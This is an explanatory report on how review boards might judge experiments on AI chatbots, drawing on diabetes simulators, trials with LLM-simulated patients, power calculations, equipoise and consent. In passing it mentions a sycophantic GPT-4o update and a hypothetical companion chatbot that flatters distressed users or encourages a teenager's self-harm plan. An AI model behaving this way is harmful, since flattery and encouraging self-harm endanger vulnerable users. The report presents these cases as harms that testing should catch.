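According to the report, over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win FDA approval. This figure is a poor measure of how often animal tests miss a danger, because it counts drugs that were safe but didn't work. It also leaves out every drug that developers abandoned because it poisoned animals, so it can't show how much harm the tests prevented.

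### A simulator that replaced animal trials

In January 2008, long before the 2025 plan, the FDA agreed that a simulator of type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, could replace animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms. Three months later, based solely on simulated results, it allowed a human trial of an artificial pancreas, according to *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009).

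The simulator contained 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each was a set of values for a model with 26 adjustable quantities, such as how strongly insulin restrains the liver's production of glucose. To test an algorithm, a researcher set a schedule of meals, and the model calculated how glucose entered the blood from the gut and how the body used it. A second model added the delays and errors of a real sensor to the readings the algorithm received. The algorithm then calculated an insulin dose, and a third model delayed the insulin on its way from the pump to the blood. The cycle repeated, and at the end the software reported measures such as how long each virtual patient's glucose was too low.

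Most earlier diabetes simulators could predict only the average result of a clinical trial. Kovatchev and colleagues needed to simulate individuals, because an algorithm that suits the average patient could badly overdose someone unusually sensitive to insulin. Their virtual adults needed from 21 to 98 units of insulin a day. The team checked that the simulator reproduced the range of insulin responses in real adults and children. They also compared simulated glucose curves with those of children in a clinical study and of adults in experiments that deliberately lowered their blood sugar.

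The first human results were encouraging. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reported that automated control reduced episodes of hypoglycemia at night from 23 to 5 and raised overnight time in the target range from 64% to 78%. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the simulator. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* states that nobody had designed these algorithms using animal experiments since the FDA's decision, although the later study in rats shows that some researchers still want an animal test before a human one.

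The simulator worked because scientists already understood the main routes glucose and insulin take through the body. The algorithm could affect the patient only by changing the insulin dose, and a blood test could measure the result within hours. A companion chatbot can affect someone's sleep, friendships and opinion of themselves over several months, and nobody has equations for these effects.

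### What the simulator got wrong

Despite these advantages, the 2008 simulator underestimated the most important harm, hypoglycemia. It was much more frequent in later human trials than in the virtual patients, according to *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014).

Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, explain what they had to change. In the original model, the rate at which tissues take up glucose in response to insulin was, in simplified notation:

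uptake = (a + b × I) × G / (k + G)

G is the glucose in the tissues, I is the strength of insulin's action, and a, b and k are constants that vary between patients. The new version replaces b × I with b × I × (1 + r × risk), where r is another constant that varies between patients. The risk term is zero while blood glucose is at or above the patient's baseline, grows as glucose falls below it, and levels off at 60 milligrams per deciliter. The new term was necessary because insulin has a stronger effect when glucose is already very low, which can make a dangerous fall worse.

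The old and new equations are identical above the baseline, so a simulator without the extra term could match patients' glucose after ordinary meals and still be wrong about low glucose levels. The original team had sensibly checked some cases of moderate hypoglycemia, but those checks did not reveal the problem.

The virtual patients had a weakness too. In 2008 the researchers had reliable data on how the model's quantities vary together, but only for adults without diabetes. They changed some of the averages to represent diabetes, then changed some again to represent adolescents and children, but assumed that patients varied around those averages as healthy adults do. A board that read only that the simulator included 100 children would not have known that they were, in effect, adjusted adults. Before accepting simulated teenagers as evidence about a companion chatbot, a board should find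 out whether any data from real teenagers went into them.

The developers tested the 2013 version against 96 glucose curves from 24 patients, and this time the simulated frequency of hypoglycemia was close to the real one. This version also rejects virtual patients with implausible traits, including any whose combination of traits is among the most unusual 5%. The rule excludes patients who could not exist, but it may also exclude some who resemble real people with unusual bodies, for whom an algorithm might be most dangerous.

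Even the improved simulator was valid only for a single meal. *UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) extended it to a full day by including changes in insulin sensitivity. As of 2022 it still did not model exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Simulators of metabolism often cover only a limited range of behavior, according to *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton). FDA acceptance of the simulator would therefore have been weak support for an algorithm meant to run for a week in a teenager who plays soccer.

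This history partly supports the claim in the rat study that simulations leave things out. It doesn't show that tests on rats would have revealed what the simulations missed, since researchers found the excess of hypoglycemia in human patients. Kovatchev and colleagues had argued that large simulations would reflect differences between patients better than small animal trials, and that may still be right. They had also warned that simulation was "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials."

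Simulation is still the best way to study some dangers. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* gives examples that are rare or would be unethical to create in a patient, such as a sensor that stops sending data or a large calibration error. A developer can test each failure on hundreds of virtual patients without hurting anyone.

### Simulated users of a medical chatbot

Besides simulating human metabolism, researchers can now easily simulate people by giving a language model a description of a person and having it answer a survey or talk to another AI system in that role. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial published in 2026 by Bean, Payne and colleagues, provides a strong test of whether such simulated users behave like real ones.

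The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a comparison group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

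Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Then they repeated the experiment in 300 conversations, with a language model in place of each participant. This simulated patient received the scenario, prompted one of the three models for help and answered the same questions.

| Result | Model alone | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Less than 34.5% |
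| Chose the best response | 56.3% | 57.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The real users did no better than the comparison group at choosing a response, and the comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times the real users' odds. A company that had tested only the models would have expected a useful medical assistant, but people in this trial were no better off with it than with a search engine.

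Information got lost at several points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, compared with 95% when given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important details out of their first message, and only 7 of the 16 added more later. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were barely more accurate. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

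A model's score on standard medical questions didn't predict how well its users did. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The simulated users succeeded too often and were too much alike. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In 26 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right response or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people given the same scenario varied much more. When repeated runs always agree, each run after the first adds little evidence, so a developer that advertises a million simulated conversations may have far less evidence than readers would assume.

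The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios real users would find difficult. If it had worked well, a 10-point rise in simulated users' accuracy from one scenario to another would have matched a rise of about 10 points among real users. The actual rise was 2 to 3 points for choosing a response, depending on the model, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. A company therefore couldn't have fixed the simulation by subtracting a constant from its scores.

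The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. They may give better advice and ask better questions, so 34.5% is a poor estimate of how people would do with a current model. They may also imitate confused patients more convincingly. Bean and colleagues tested one fairly simple way of simulating patients, and a more varied set of simulated people might have done better. But a company that says its newer simulation has solved the problem should be able to show a similar comparison with real users.

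The participants were themselves stand-ins for patients, since they were healthy people imagining an illness. Someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it less well, or ignore the chatbot and call an ambulance. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed with invented scenarios.

The trial is also evidence against a developer's claim that simulation is the only alternative to a large release. Participants gave informed consent, nobody had to rely on the chatbot for a real illness, and an Oxford ethics committee approved the study. It took less than eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total.

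### The test an analogue must pass

Tests on animals or simulated people can stand in for human testing only if they predict the effect of the intervention, including any harms, on the population that the experiment will expose. The effect is the difference between what happens to people who get the new version and what would have happened to them without it.

Developers can easily test the wrong thing when checking whether simulated people can stand in for real ones. They might show that both groups give the same survey answers, for example that 60% of each trust medical advice from a chatbot. That match describes attitudes at one moment, so it can't show how many people would trust the advice after eight weeks with a chatbot that flatters them.

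Even a correct prediction of the average effect may not be enough. Suppose the companion chatbot's developer measures well-being on a 100-point scale and simulates the million people who would get the new version. The simulation predicts that everyone will gain one point. That average is correct, but adults would actually gain slightly more than one point and teenagers would be much worse off.

| Users | Number | Simulated change | Real change |
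|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 960,000 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Aged 13 to 17 | 40,000 | +1.0 | −11.0 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The simulation gets the average exactly right but misses serious harm to 40,000 teenagers. In this example, separate results for each age group would reveal the error. They wouldn't help if the harm fell on the loneliest few percent of users of every age, so a board should ask the developer which users are most likely to be hurt and examine the results for those users separately.

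Rare harms are even easier to miss. About 200 of the million users would have an emergency in eight weeks anyway. If teenagers have the same background rate as everyone else, about 8 of those 200 would be teenagers. If the new version doubled teenagers' risk, 16 of them would have an emergency, and the total would rise to 208. A simulation that predicted 200 would be within 4% of the true total but would miss all the harm the new version caused.

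The developer also has to simulate the right outcome. Simulated users who perfectly copied the ratings of OpenAI's A/B testers would also have rated the sycophantic GPT-4o update highly, giving the company one more reason to release it.

A board can ask a developer to run its simulation on past updates whose effects on users the developer already knows, including at least one that did harm, and show that the simulation would have identified the harmful one. The people who build the simulation shouldn't see those effects before the test, because they could adjust the simulation until it gave the right answers. A developer with no record of how past updates affected users can't show that its simulation predicts harm. The same standard applies to AI that predicts what an unconscious patient would choose.

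### How to use the results

Analogues are better at ruling out bad versions than at showing that a version is safe. Suppose a simulated 15-year-old tells the companion chatbot about a plan for self-harm, and the chatbot encourages the plan. This proves that the version can respond that way. If a real child could plausibly write similar messages, the board can refuse to let the version proceed, even if the simulated child is unrealistic in other respects.

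A good response proves much less. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 simulated conversations and finds no dangerous replies. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 3 in 10,000. If each of the million users had one such conversation, up to 300 could still get a dangerous reply. This calculation also assumes that the simulated conversations are independent and resemble the ones real users would have. The conversations with simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study met neither condition.

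Passing a test with simulated users is also weaker evidence if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it satisfies the same simulated users, because the new version may only have learned to handle those conversations. The board could have someone outside the product team keep a separate set of scenarios that the developers never see, and use it only to test versions that are otherwise ready.

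Ruling out a version can also be a mistake. An animal may react badly to a medicine that would have been safe for people, and patients then lose a useful treatment. Wrongly rejecting a chatbot usually does less harm, because the developer can change the model and try again. If the developer thinks a scenario the model failed is too unrealistic to count, it should have to explain why real users wouldn't behave that way.

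Versions that pass can move on to a small study with consenting adults, like the one Bean and colleagues ran. For a system that reads scans or sorts applications, the next step might be a silent trial, in which it runs on live cases while nobody sees or acts on its output. A companion chatbot can't be tested this way, because a conversation requires someone to read its replies and answer them.

The board should reject the simulation if the developer of the companion chatbot reports that a million simulated users went eight weeks without a mental health emergency. Among a million real users, about 200 would have had one in that time, even on the old version.

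## Weighing the risks and choosing the comparison group

Once a board has judged the evidence from simulations, it has to decide whether the remaining danger is worth what the experiment could teach. The MRCT Center's framework tells boards to check that someone has analyzed the risks of the AI system, but its examples, such as poor clinical decisions and leaked data, mostly concern participants. A list of harms arranged by who would suffer them makes it harder to forget everyone else. For the invented companion chatbot, it might begin like this:

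| Who is affected | Possible harm from the new version | How the company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Dependence on the chatbot, lost sleep, a mental health emergency | Surveys, and records of emergencies from outside the app |
| People around them | A child or partner gets less attention, or a parent has to handle a crisis | Interviews with some users' families |
| Groups | Teenagers or the loneliest users do much worse than the average | Separate results for each group |
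| Society | Other companies copy a training method that rewards flattery | Probably not from this experiment |

Each listed risk needs an estimate of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether it could be undone. The board should also note who benefits. A participant who risks losing some sleep gets to use a chatbot, but the participant's child gets nothing, so it would be odd to offset the child's loss against the participant's enjoyment.

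Harm to groups is the hardest of these for the existing rules to handle. SACHRP pointed out that the rules' drafters were responding to biomedical scandals and wrote against physical injuries that everyone recognizes as harm. It doubted that protecting a group's members one at a time is enough when an AI system's reasoning is opaque. Native American tribes can adapt the Common Rule to their communities because they are sovereign, but groups such as teenagers and people with depression can't.

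### The clause on long-range effects

The last row of the table raises the question of long-range effects. A clause in the Common Rule bars boards from counting these among a study's risks, but it covers only the effects of applying the findings. If a participant neglects his daughter during the eight weeks of the chatbot experiment, that is an effect of the experiment itself, so the clause doesn't stop a board from considering it. But the rule doesn't clearly require the board to do so, since the daughter isn't a human subject. SACHRP had written a separate recommendation on protecting people in her position and wanted boards to read it alongside its advice on AI.

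In *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter of an online textbook on clinical trials, Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady note that boards may interpret the exclusion differently, and worry that it leaves little room to consider injustices that AI systems tend to perpetuate. According to SACHRP, consent forms have a related imbalance, because they must describe the benefits that other people can reasonably expect from the research but only the risks to the subject.

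There is still a good reason for the clause. A board that could reject a study because of how people might use the results could also reject one because it disliked the likely answer. The Academic Freedom Alliance's *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026) describes boards as already drifting steadily from assessing risks to human subjects toward supervising the political implications of research, and calls this an "ongoing threat to academic freedom." Anyone who wants to repeal the clause needs an answer to that complaint. One possible answer is to have a separate body, with different powers, examine the effects on society.

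### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has tried this since 2020. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Researchers applying for a grant from the university's AI institute also submit about a page on the project's main risks to society and to groups within it, with a plan for reducing them. The institute first judges the proposals on merit. A panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reviews the proposals the institute wants to fund. The panel can approve a proposal, send comments or ask for a conversation, and the institute releases no money until the process is complete. An IRB, by contrast, controls when researchers may start collecting data, and they have usually settled the design by then.

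In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for small "seed" grants. It asked for at least one round of changes or answers on all the large proposals and 29% of the seed grants. One large proposal was to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. It also noted that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might favor those who were easiest to keep over poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project.

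In a less successful case, a team developing sensors to detect stress at work admitted that oppressive employers might misuse them, but offered no specific protection. After meeting with the panel, the team promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper, and the panel accepted this. Such explanations seem unlikely to restrain an employer who has already bought the sensors.

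Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% thought the process had influenced their project's design, as did four of the six (67%) who had exchanged comments with the panel. All 23 respondents were willing to go through it again. Of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change they had made, though one had rebuilt a project about buildings around privacy. The survey took no measurements before the review, and a few researchers had applied to the program because they liked the idea of an ethics review. So the results show that researchers tolerate the process and that it sometimes changes a design, but nobody has measured whether it reduces harm to society.

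The panel noticed issues that researchers had missed. Researchers raised possible harm to particular subgroups in 7 of the 35 seed proposals, while panelists raised it in 11. In Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, one of the review's founders, recalls a team that had thought carefully about every risk its wearable robots posed to participants but had not considered the privacy of later users.

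By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. Researchers on one project were building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic and realized someone could use it to design poisons. The panel thought their first safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted policymakers and companies, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for more help, which led it to develop a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine.

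Magnus thought the biggest challenge was scale, since a panel that can handle 40 proposals may not cope with 4,000. A company copying the process would have a second problem, because the Stanford panel has influence over researchers only while they are waiting for a grant. Inside a company, the nearest equivalent to the grant is probably permission to release.

### When a small risk reaches a million people

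The definition of minimal risk doesn't include the number of participants. If the companion chatbot's new version raised the rate of mental health emergencies by 10%, a user's risk over eight weeks would rise from 2 in 10,000 to 2.2 in 10,000. The extra risk is 1 in 50,000, which a board could easily call minimal. But 1 million people would get the new version, so the company should expect 20 extra emergencies.

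The figure for one person is still the right one for someone deciding whether to take part, because their risk doesn't depend on how many others join. The board, however, is deciding whether the whole experiment should happen, so it needs the total. It should count possible benefits in the same way, since a version that lowered the rate by 10% would spare 20 people an emergency.

The experiment would also be poor at detecting those 20 cases. Even if the two versions were equally safe, the groups would rarely have exactly the same number of emergencies. Let A be the number expected in the group on the old version and B the number expected in the group on the new one. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about the square root of the expected number, and the difference between two such counts varies by about √(A + B). Dividing the expected difference by this variation gives

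z = (B − A) / √(A + B)

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times the variation, a threshold that two equally safe versions would cross by chance 5% of the time. The probability of detecting a real increase is then approximately

Φ(z − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a 10% rise the steps are:

1. The old version's group expects 200 emergencies and the new version's group 220, a difference of 20.
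2. The typical variation is √420, or about 20.5.
3. Dividing 20 by 20.5 gives a z of about 0.98.
4. Subtracting 1.96 gives −0.98, and about 16% of the bell curve lies below that point.

The company would therefore miss the increase about five times out of six. Larger increases are much easier to see:

| Rise in emergencies | Extra cases among 1 million users | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
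| 10% | 20 | 16% |
| 20% | 40 | 48% |
| 30% | 60 | 80% |
| 50% | 100 | 99% |

A report of "no statistically significant increase" would offer little reassurance here. Suppose each group had exactly 200 emergencies. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with that result, would run from about 39 fewer emergencies to 39 more. If the company then gave the new version to all 10 million users, the upper end would mean about 390 extra emergencies every eight weeks. A board should ask for this interval and the number of emergencies it implies after release.

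For an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise, the company would need about 8.2 million people in each group, but it has only 10 million users. It could instead keep each group at 1 million people and run the comparison for about 66 weeks, if the effect stayed constant that long. With 100,000 people in each group, a tenth as many would be exposed to the new version, but the chance of detecting even a 50% rise would fall to 29%.

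The figures for teenagers are worse. If the new version doubled their emergencies from 8 to 16, the formula gives a 37% chance of noticing the increase, and it overestimates that chance when counts are this small.

All these figures assume that the company learns of every emergency. If it learned of only half of them, its chance of detecting a 10% rise would drop from 16% to 10%. It would also have to learn of the same share of emergencies in both groups. Otherwise, a new version that encouraged users to confide more might appear dangerous only because more of them mentioned a hospital visit.

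A board can improve the odds of detecting harm somewhat by asking the company to act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. If the company looked only for increases and treated anything above 1.28 times the typical variation as a warning, it would notice a 10% rise 38% of the time. It would also get a false alarm in one out of ten experiments where the new version was no more dangerous than the old one. That rate seems reasonable if a warning leads to a closer look, but high if it leads to cancelling the product. The company can also measure more common problems that might precede an emergency, such as severe distress or dependence on the chatbot, though it would need evidence that they predict emergencies.

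### Equipoise

A comparison gives some people a version that may turn out to be worse. Medical ethicists usually justify this by equipoise, which means uncertainty about which of the two treatments is better. Under equipoise, researchers don't knowingly give anyone the inferior treatment. The uncertainty has to exist among informed experts generally, because an individual researcher may be overconfident.

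For an AI product, the board has to specify what the uncertainty is about. The developer of the companion chatbot trained the new version on users' ratings, so it can be fairly confident that users will like it more, but it doesn't know whether the new version will cause more emergencies or fewer. There is therefore equipoise on safety, which is what should matter to the board. If the company's own testers had warned that the new version flattered people in distress, the uncertainty about safety would be much smaller and the experiment much harder to defend.

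There may also be equipoise for some users and not for others. A company with good reason to expect harm to teenagers can't use its uncertainty about adults to justify including teenagers in the experiment.

### Withholding a safer version

Equipoise is a bigger problem for holdout groups. Suppose the company later develops a safety change that makes the chatbot better at recognizing a crisis and directing the user to human help. It gives the change to 9 million users and withholds it from 1 million for eight weeks. If the change prevents 10% of emergencies, 20 people in the holdout group will have an emergency that it would have prevented.

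If the company's purpose is to see whether the change reduces the time people spend in the app, those 20 people will have been harmed for commercial information. Measuring engagement isn't a good enough reason to withhold a change the company already believes is safer. A board should look for a reason that concerns users' safety, and some doubt that only a comparison can settle.

Doubts about whether a safety feature helps are common. A crisis message might help some users and lead others to stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI's sycophantic update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, so a company's belief in its own improvements deserves some skepticism. Without a holdout group that doesn't receive the message, a company could only compare emergencies before and after its launch, and a change of season or a frightening news story could easily hide the effect. The company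 might then keep an ineffective safety feature for years, thinking the problem solved, and other companies might copy it.

The case for a holdout depends partly on whether it could show if the change works. Comparing 1 million people with the other 9 million is more informative than comparing two groups of 1 million, because chance affects the emergency rate less in a larger group. By the same method as before, the company would have about a 27% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in emergencies, 77% for a 20% reduction and 98% for a 30% reduction. If staff expect a modest benefit of around 10%, a board could reasonably refuse the holdout, because it would leave 20 people to suffer avoidable emergencies and would probably still not show whether the change works. If staff hope for 30% but seriously doubt that the change does anything, the holdout is easier to justify, provided it has an end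 date and a stopping rule.

If the company gives the safety change to all the most vulnerable users and withholds it only from others, it protects the people most likely to need it but learns nothing about whether the change works for them. Where experts already have good evidence that the change benefits vulnerable users, protecting them should come first.

### The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial

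The choice of comparison group also limits what an experiment can find out. Two trials of chatbots, both with volunteers, made very different choices.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. A commercial IRB approved the trial. The researchers recruited American adults online, obtained their informed consent, and paid $100 to each person who finished. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the researchers watched for extreme use but saw none.

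The trial randomly assigned people to one of nine groups. A third used text, a third a neutral voice and a third a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Within each of these, a third talked about anything they liked, a third received a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and a third received an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. Each week the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive and harmful use.

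Allowing for how long people used the chatbot, those assigned to either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. Loneliness differed by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open conversation. The advantages of voice faded among people who used it for longer, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

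People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. This is its most alarming result, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT. Although they adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

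Across all nine groups, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both. The condition they called the control was ordinary text ChatGPT, so the trial could compare kinds of chatbot with each other, but not with a month without one.

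Dropout is another weakness. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study and entered the analysis. The researchers excluded people for reasons such as skipping the daily task three days in a row. If some people stopped because the conversations upset them, the results omit the participants a board would most want to know about.

Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined the trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million real conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

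Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people without a chatbot. The 21-day trial assigned its 183 participants either to talk daily to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with the games, and four weeks later the games were more habit-forming. This is the right comparison for the question the larger trial left open. But with about 90 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.4 standard deviations, and three weeks is a short time for a friendship to develop.

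Studies without random assignment can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, another companion service, twice, about a year apart. It linked sustained companionship with the chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users had chosen how much to rely on the chatbot, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial would be. Its findings are still a reason to run longer trials.

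### The Therabot trial

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Dartmouth College researchers Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, with several colleagues, tested Therabot, a chatbot built on dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioral therapy. They advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave some of them Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list as the comparison group. The Therabot group received a daily prompt to use the chatbot for four weeks, then could use it as they wished for another four.

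Therabot's users improved more than the people on the waiting list in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. On average, users sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with the program. They rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

Because one group had no access to Therabot, the trial could show that getting it was better than waiting for it. Fang and colleagues couldn't reach that kind of conclusion. A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people on it receive no daily attention and know they are missing the treatment, and both could affect how they say they feel. The improvement might have come from the therapy or from having something encouraging to do every day. Heinz and colleagues call for a future trial with an active comparison group and another against human therapy of similar length.

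The waiting list raises the same ethical question as a holdout, since it delayed a possible treatment for people who were ill. Equipoise makes the delay easier to defend, because this was the first randomized trial of Therabot and nobody had good evidence that it worked. That defense will be weaker for the next trial, now that there is some evidence of benefit. Comparing Therabot with another form of support would be fairer to participants and more informative.

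During the Therabot trial, staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies, including medical advice, 13 times. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people used Therabot, so there was about one safety intervention for every seven users. At that rate, a million similar patients would need about 140,000 safety interventions over the same period. Because the trial tested a chatbot supervised by staff, its results can't support releasing the same program without supervision. Most users of a companion chatbot aren't patients, but the invented company would still have to explain who would do this work.

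### What the old version can't reveal

The companion chatbot's developer plans to compare its new version with its old one, much as Fang and colleagues compared kinds of ChatGPT. That is a suitable comparison for deciding which version to offer. But the 200 emergencies expected in the old version's group include any that the old version itself causes. If both versions were equally harmful, the experiment would show no difference between them, and the company might announce that its chatbot was safe.

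Finding out whether the product is harmful at all would require a group without the chatbot. Taking it away from people who depend on it could hurt them, so it might be better to recruit adults who have never used one and randomly assign them either the chatbot or another daily activity. A trial with 1,000 volunteers could measure loneliness and dependence reasonably well, but it would be far too small to compare how often emergencies occur, so it could not replace the larger experiment.

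## Obtaining consent, and deciding when it may be waived

People can give informed consent only if someone has explained the experiment to them, they understand it, and they are free to refuse. HHS's published text of the Common Rule lists what researchers must tell them. Researchers must say that the project is research and describe its purpose, length, procedures, foreseeable risks and benefits, and any suitable alternatives. The consent form must also cover confidentiality, the right to leave, and whom to contact with a question or after an injury. If the risk is more than minimal, the form must say whether injured participants will get treatment or compensation. The key facts must come first, in language the participant understands, and the form should include whatever a reasonable person would want to know before deciding.

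None of these items is specific to AI. A consent form could include all of them and still leave out facts that would change someone's mind about talking to a chatbot for eight weeks.

### What to tell participants about an AI system

Participants should know that they are dealing with an AI, and whether a person ever writes or edits its replies, but this knowledge may not protect them from persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked with a language model about topics such as the best time of day to exercise, but some believed it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey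 experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, in which labeling policy messages as AI-written did not change their effect.

The better reason for telling people that a study involves AI is that some would decline if they knew. If the system will try to change their opinions, the consent form should include that too, because the word "AI" alone doesn't convey it.

The form should also explain that the system may change during the study. The Common Rule has two provisions that help, both required only "when appropriate": a warning that a procedure may carry unforeseeable risks, and a promise to tell participants about new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Neither is enough if the developer retrains the model mid-study, because consent to talk to a formal assistant doesn't extend to one that tells participants it missed them. Participants could accept some changes in advance,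 such as bug fixes, while the developer agrees to ask again before others, such as training the model on a new kind of reward or letting it remember past conversations.

People also need to know what the system records and who can read it. The chatbot platform built for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) had a dashboard where researchers could read transcripts. The researchers also asked participants who already used an AI to provide a document containing the preferences it had stored about them. A consent form for such a study should list the text, voice recordings and imported files the system keeps, and anything it infers about the participant, such as mood or politics.

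The consent form for a companion chatbot study should make clear whether anyone will respond if a participant writes about suicide at three in the morning. A participant who wrongly assumes that researchers are alerted to such messages may wait for help that isn't coming. Velez and colleagues did have software that alerted the research team to unsafe exchanges.

### Training on conversations, and the limits of withdrawal

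A consent form needs to ask separately for permission to train later models on a participant's conversations. If a study collects identifiable private information, the Common Rule requires the form to state whether researchers might remove the identifiers and use the information in future studies. A company could include that statement without mentioning training, on the grounds that improving a product isn't a research study.

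The rule requires more candor for "broad consent," which covers storing identifiable information and reusing it in later research. Unless participants will be told about each later study, the researcher must tell them that they won't be, and that they might have refused some of those studies. A company could give users nearly the same statement when asking to train on their conversations.

If someone refuses broad consent, a board can't later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's identifiable information. This rule protects only people who were asked, so a researcher who never asks can still seek a waiver later. A board can remove this incentive not to ask by requiring researchers to request broad consent.

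Participants may leave a study at any time, but leaving can't always undo the effect their conversations have had on a model. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model does better on the training examples. Each conversation slightly changes a huge number of weights that other conversations also change, so the developer can't simply delete one participant's contribution from the finished model.

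| What a departing participant may want | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| No further recording | Stop at once |
| Deletion of stored conversations | Delete them, if it has kept track of every copy |
| No use in the next model | Leave them out, if training hasn't begun |
| No trace in a model already trained | Retrain from a point before the conversations went in, which can be very expensive |
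| No trace in a model that others have downloaded | Nothing reliable |

"Machine unlearning" methods are designed to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. One person's conversations usually have a negligible effect on a large model, so many participants may not mind if some influence is left. But models sometimes reproduce unusual passages from their training data word for word, and such a passage could contain somebody's name and medical history.

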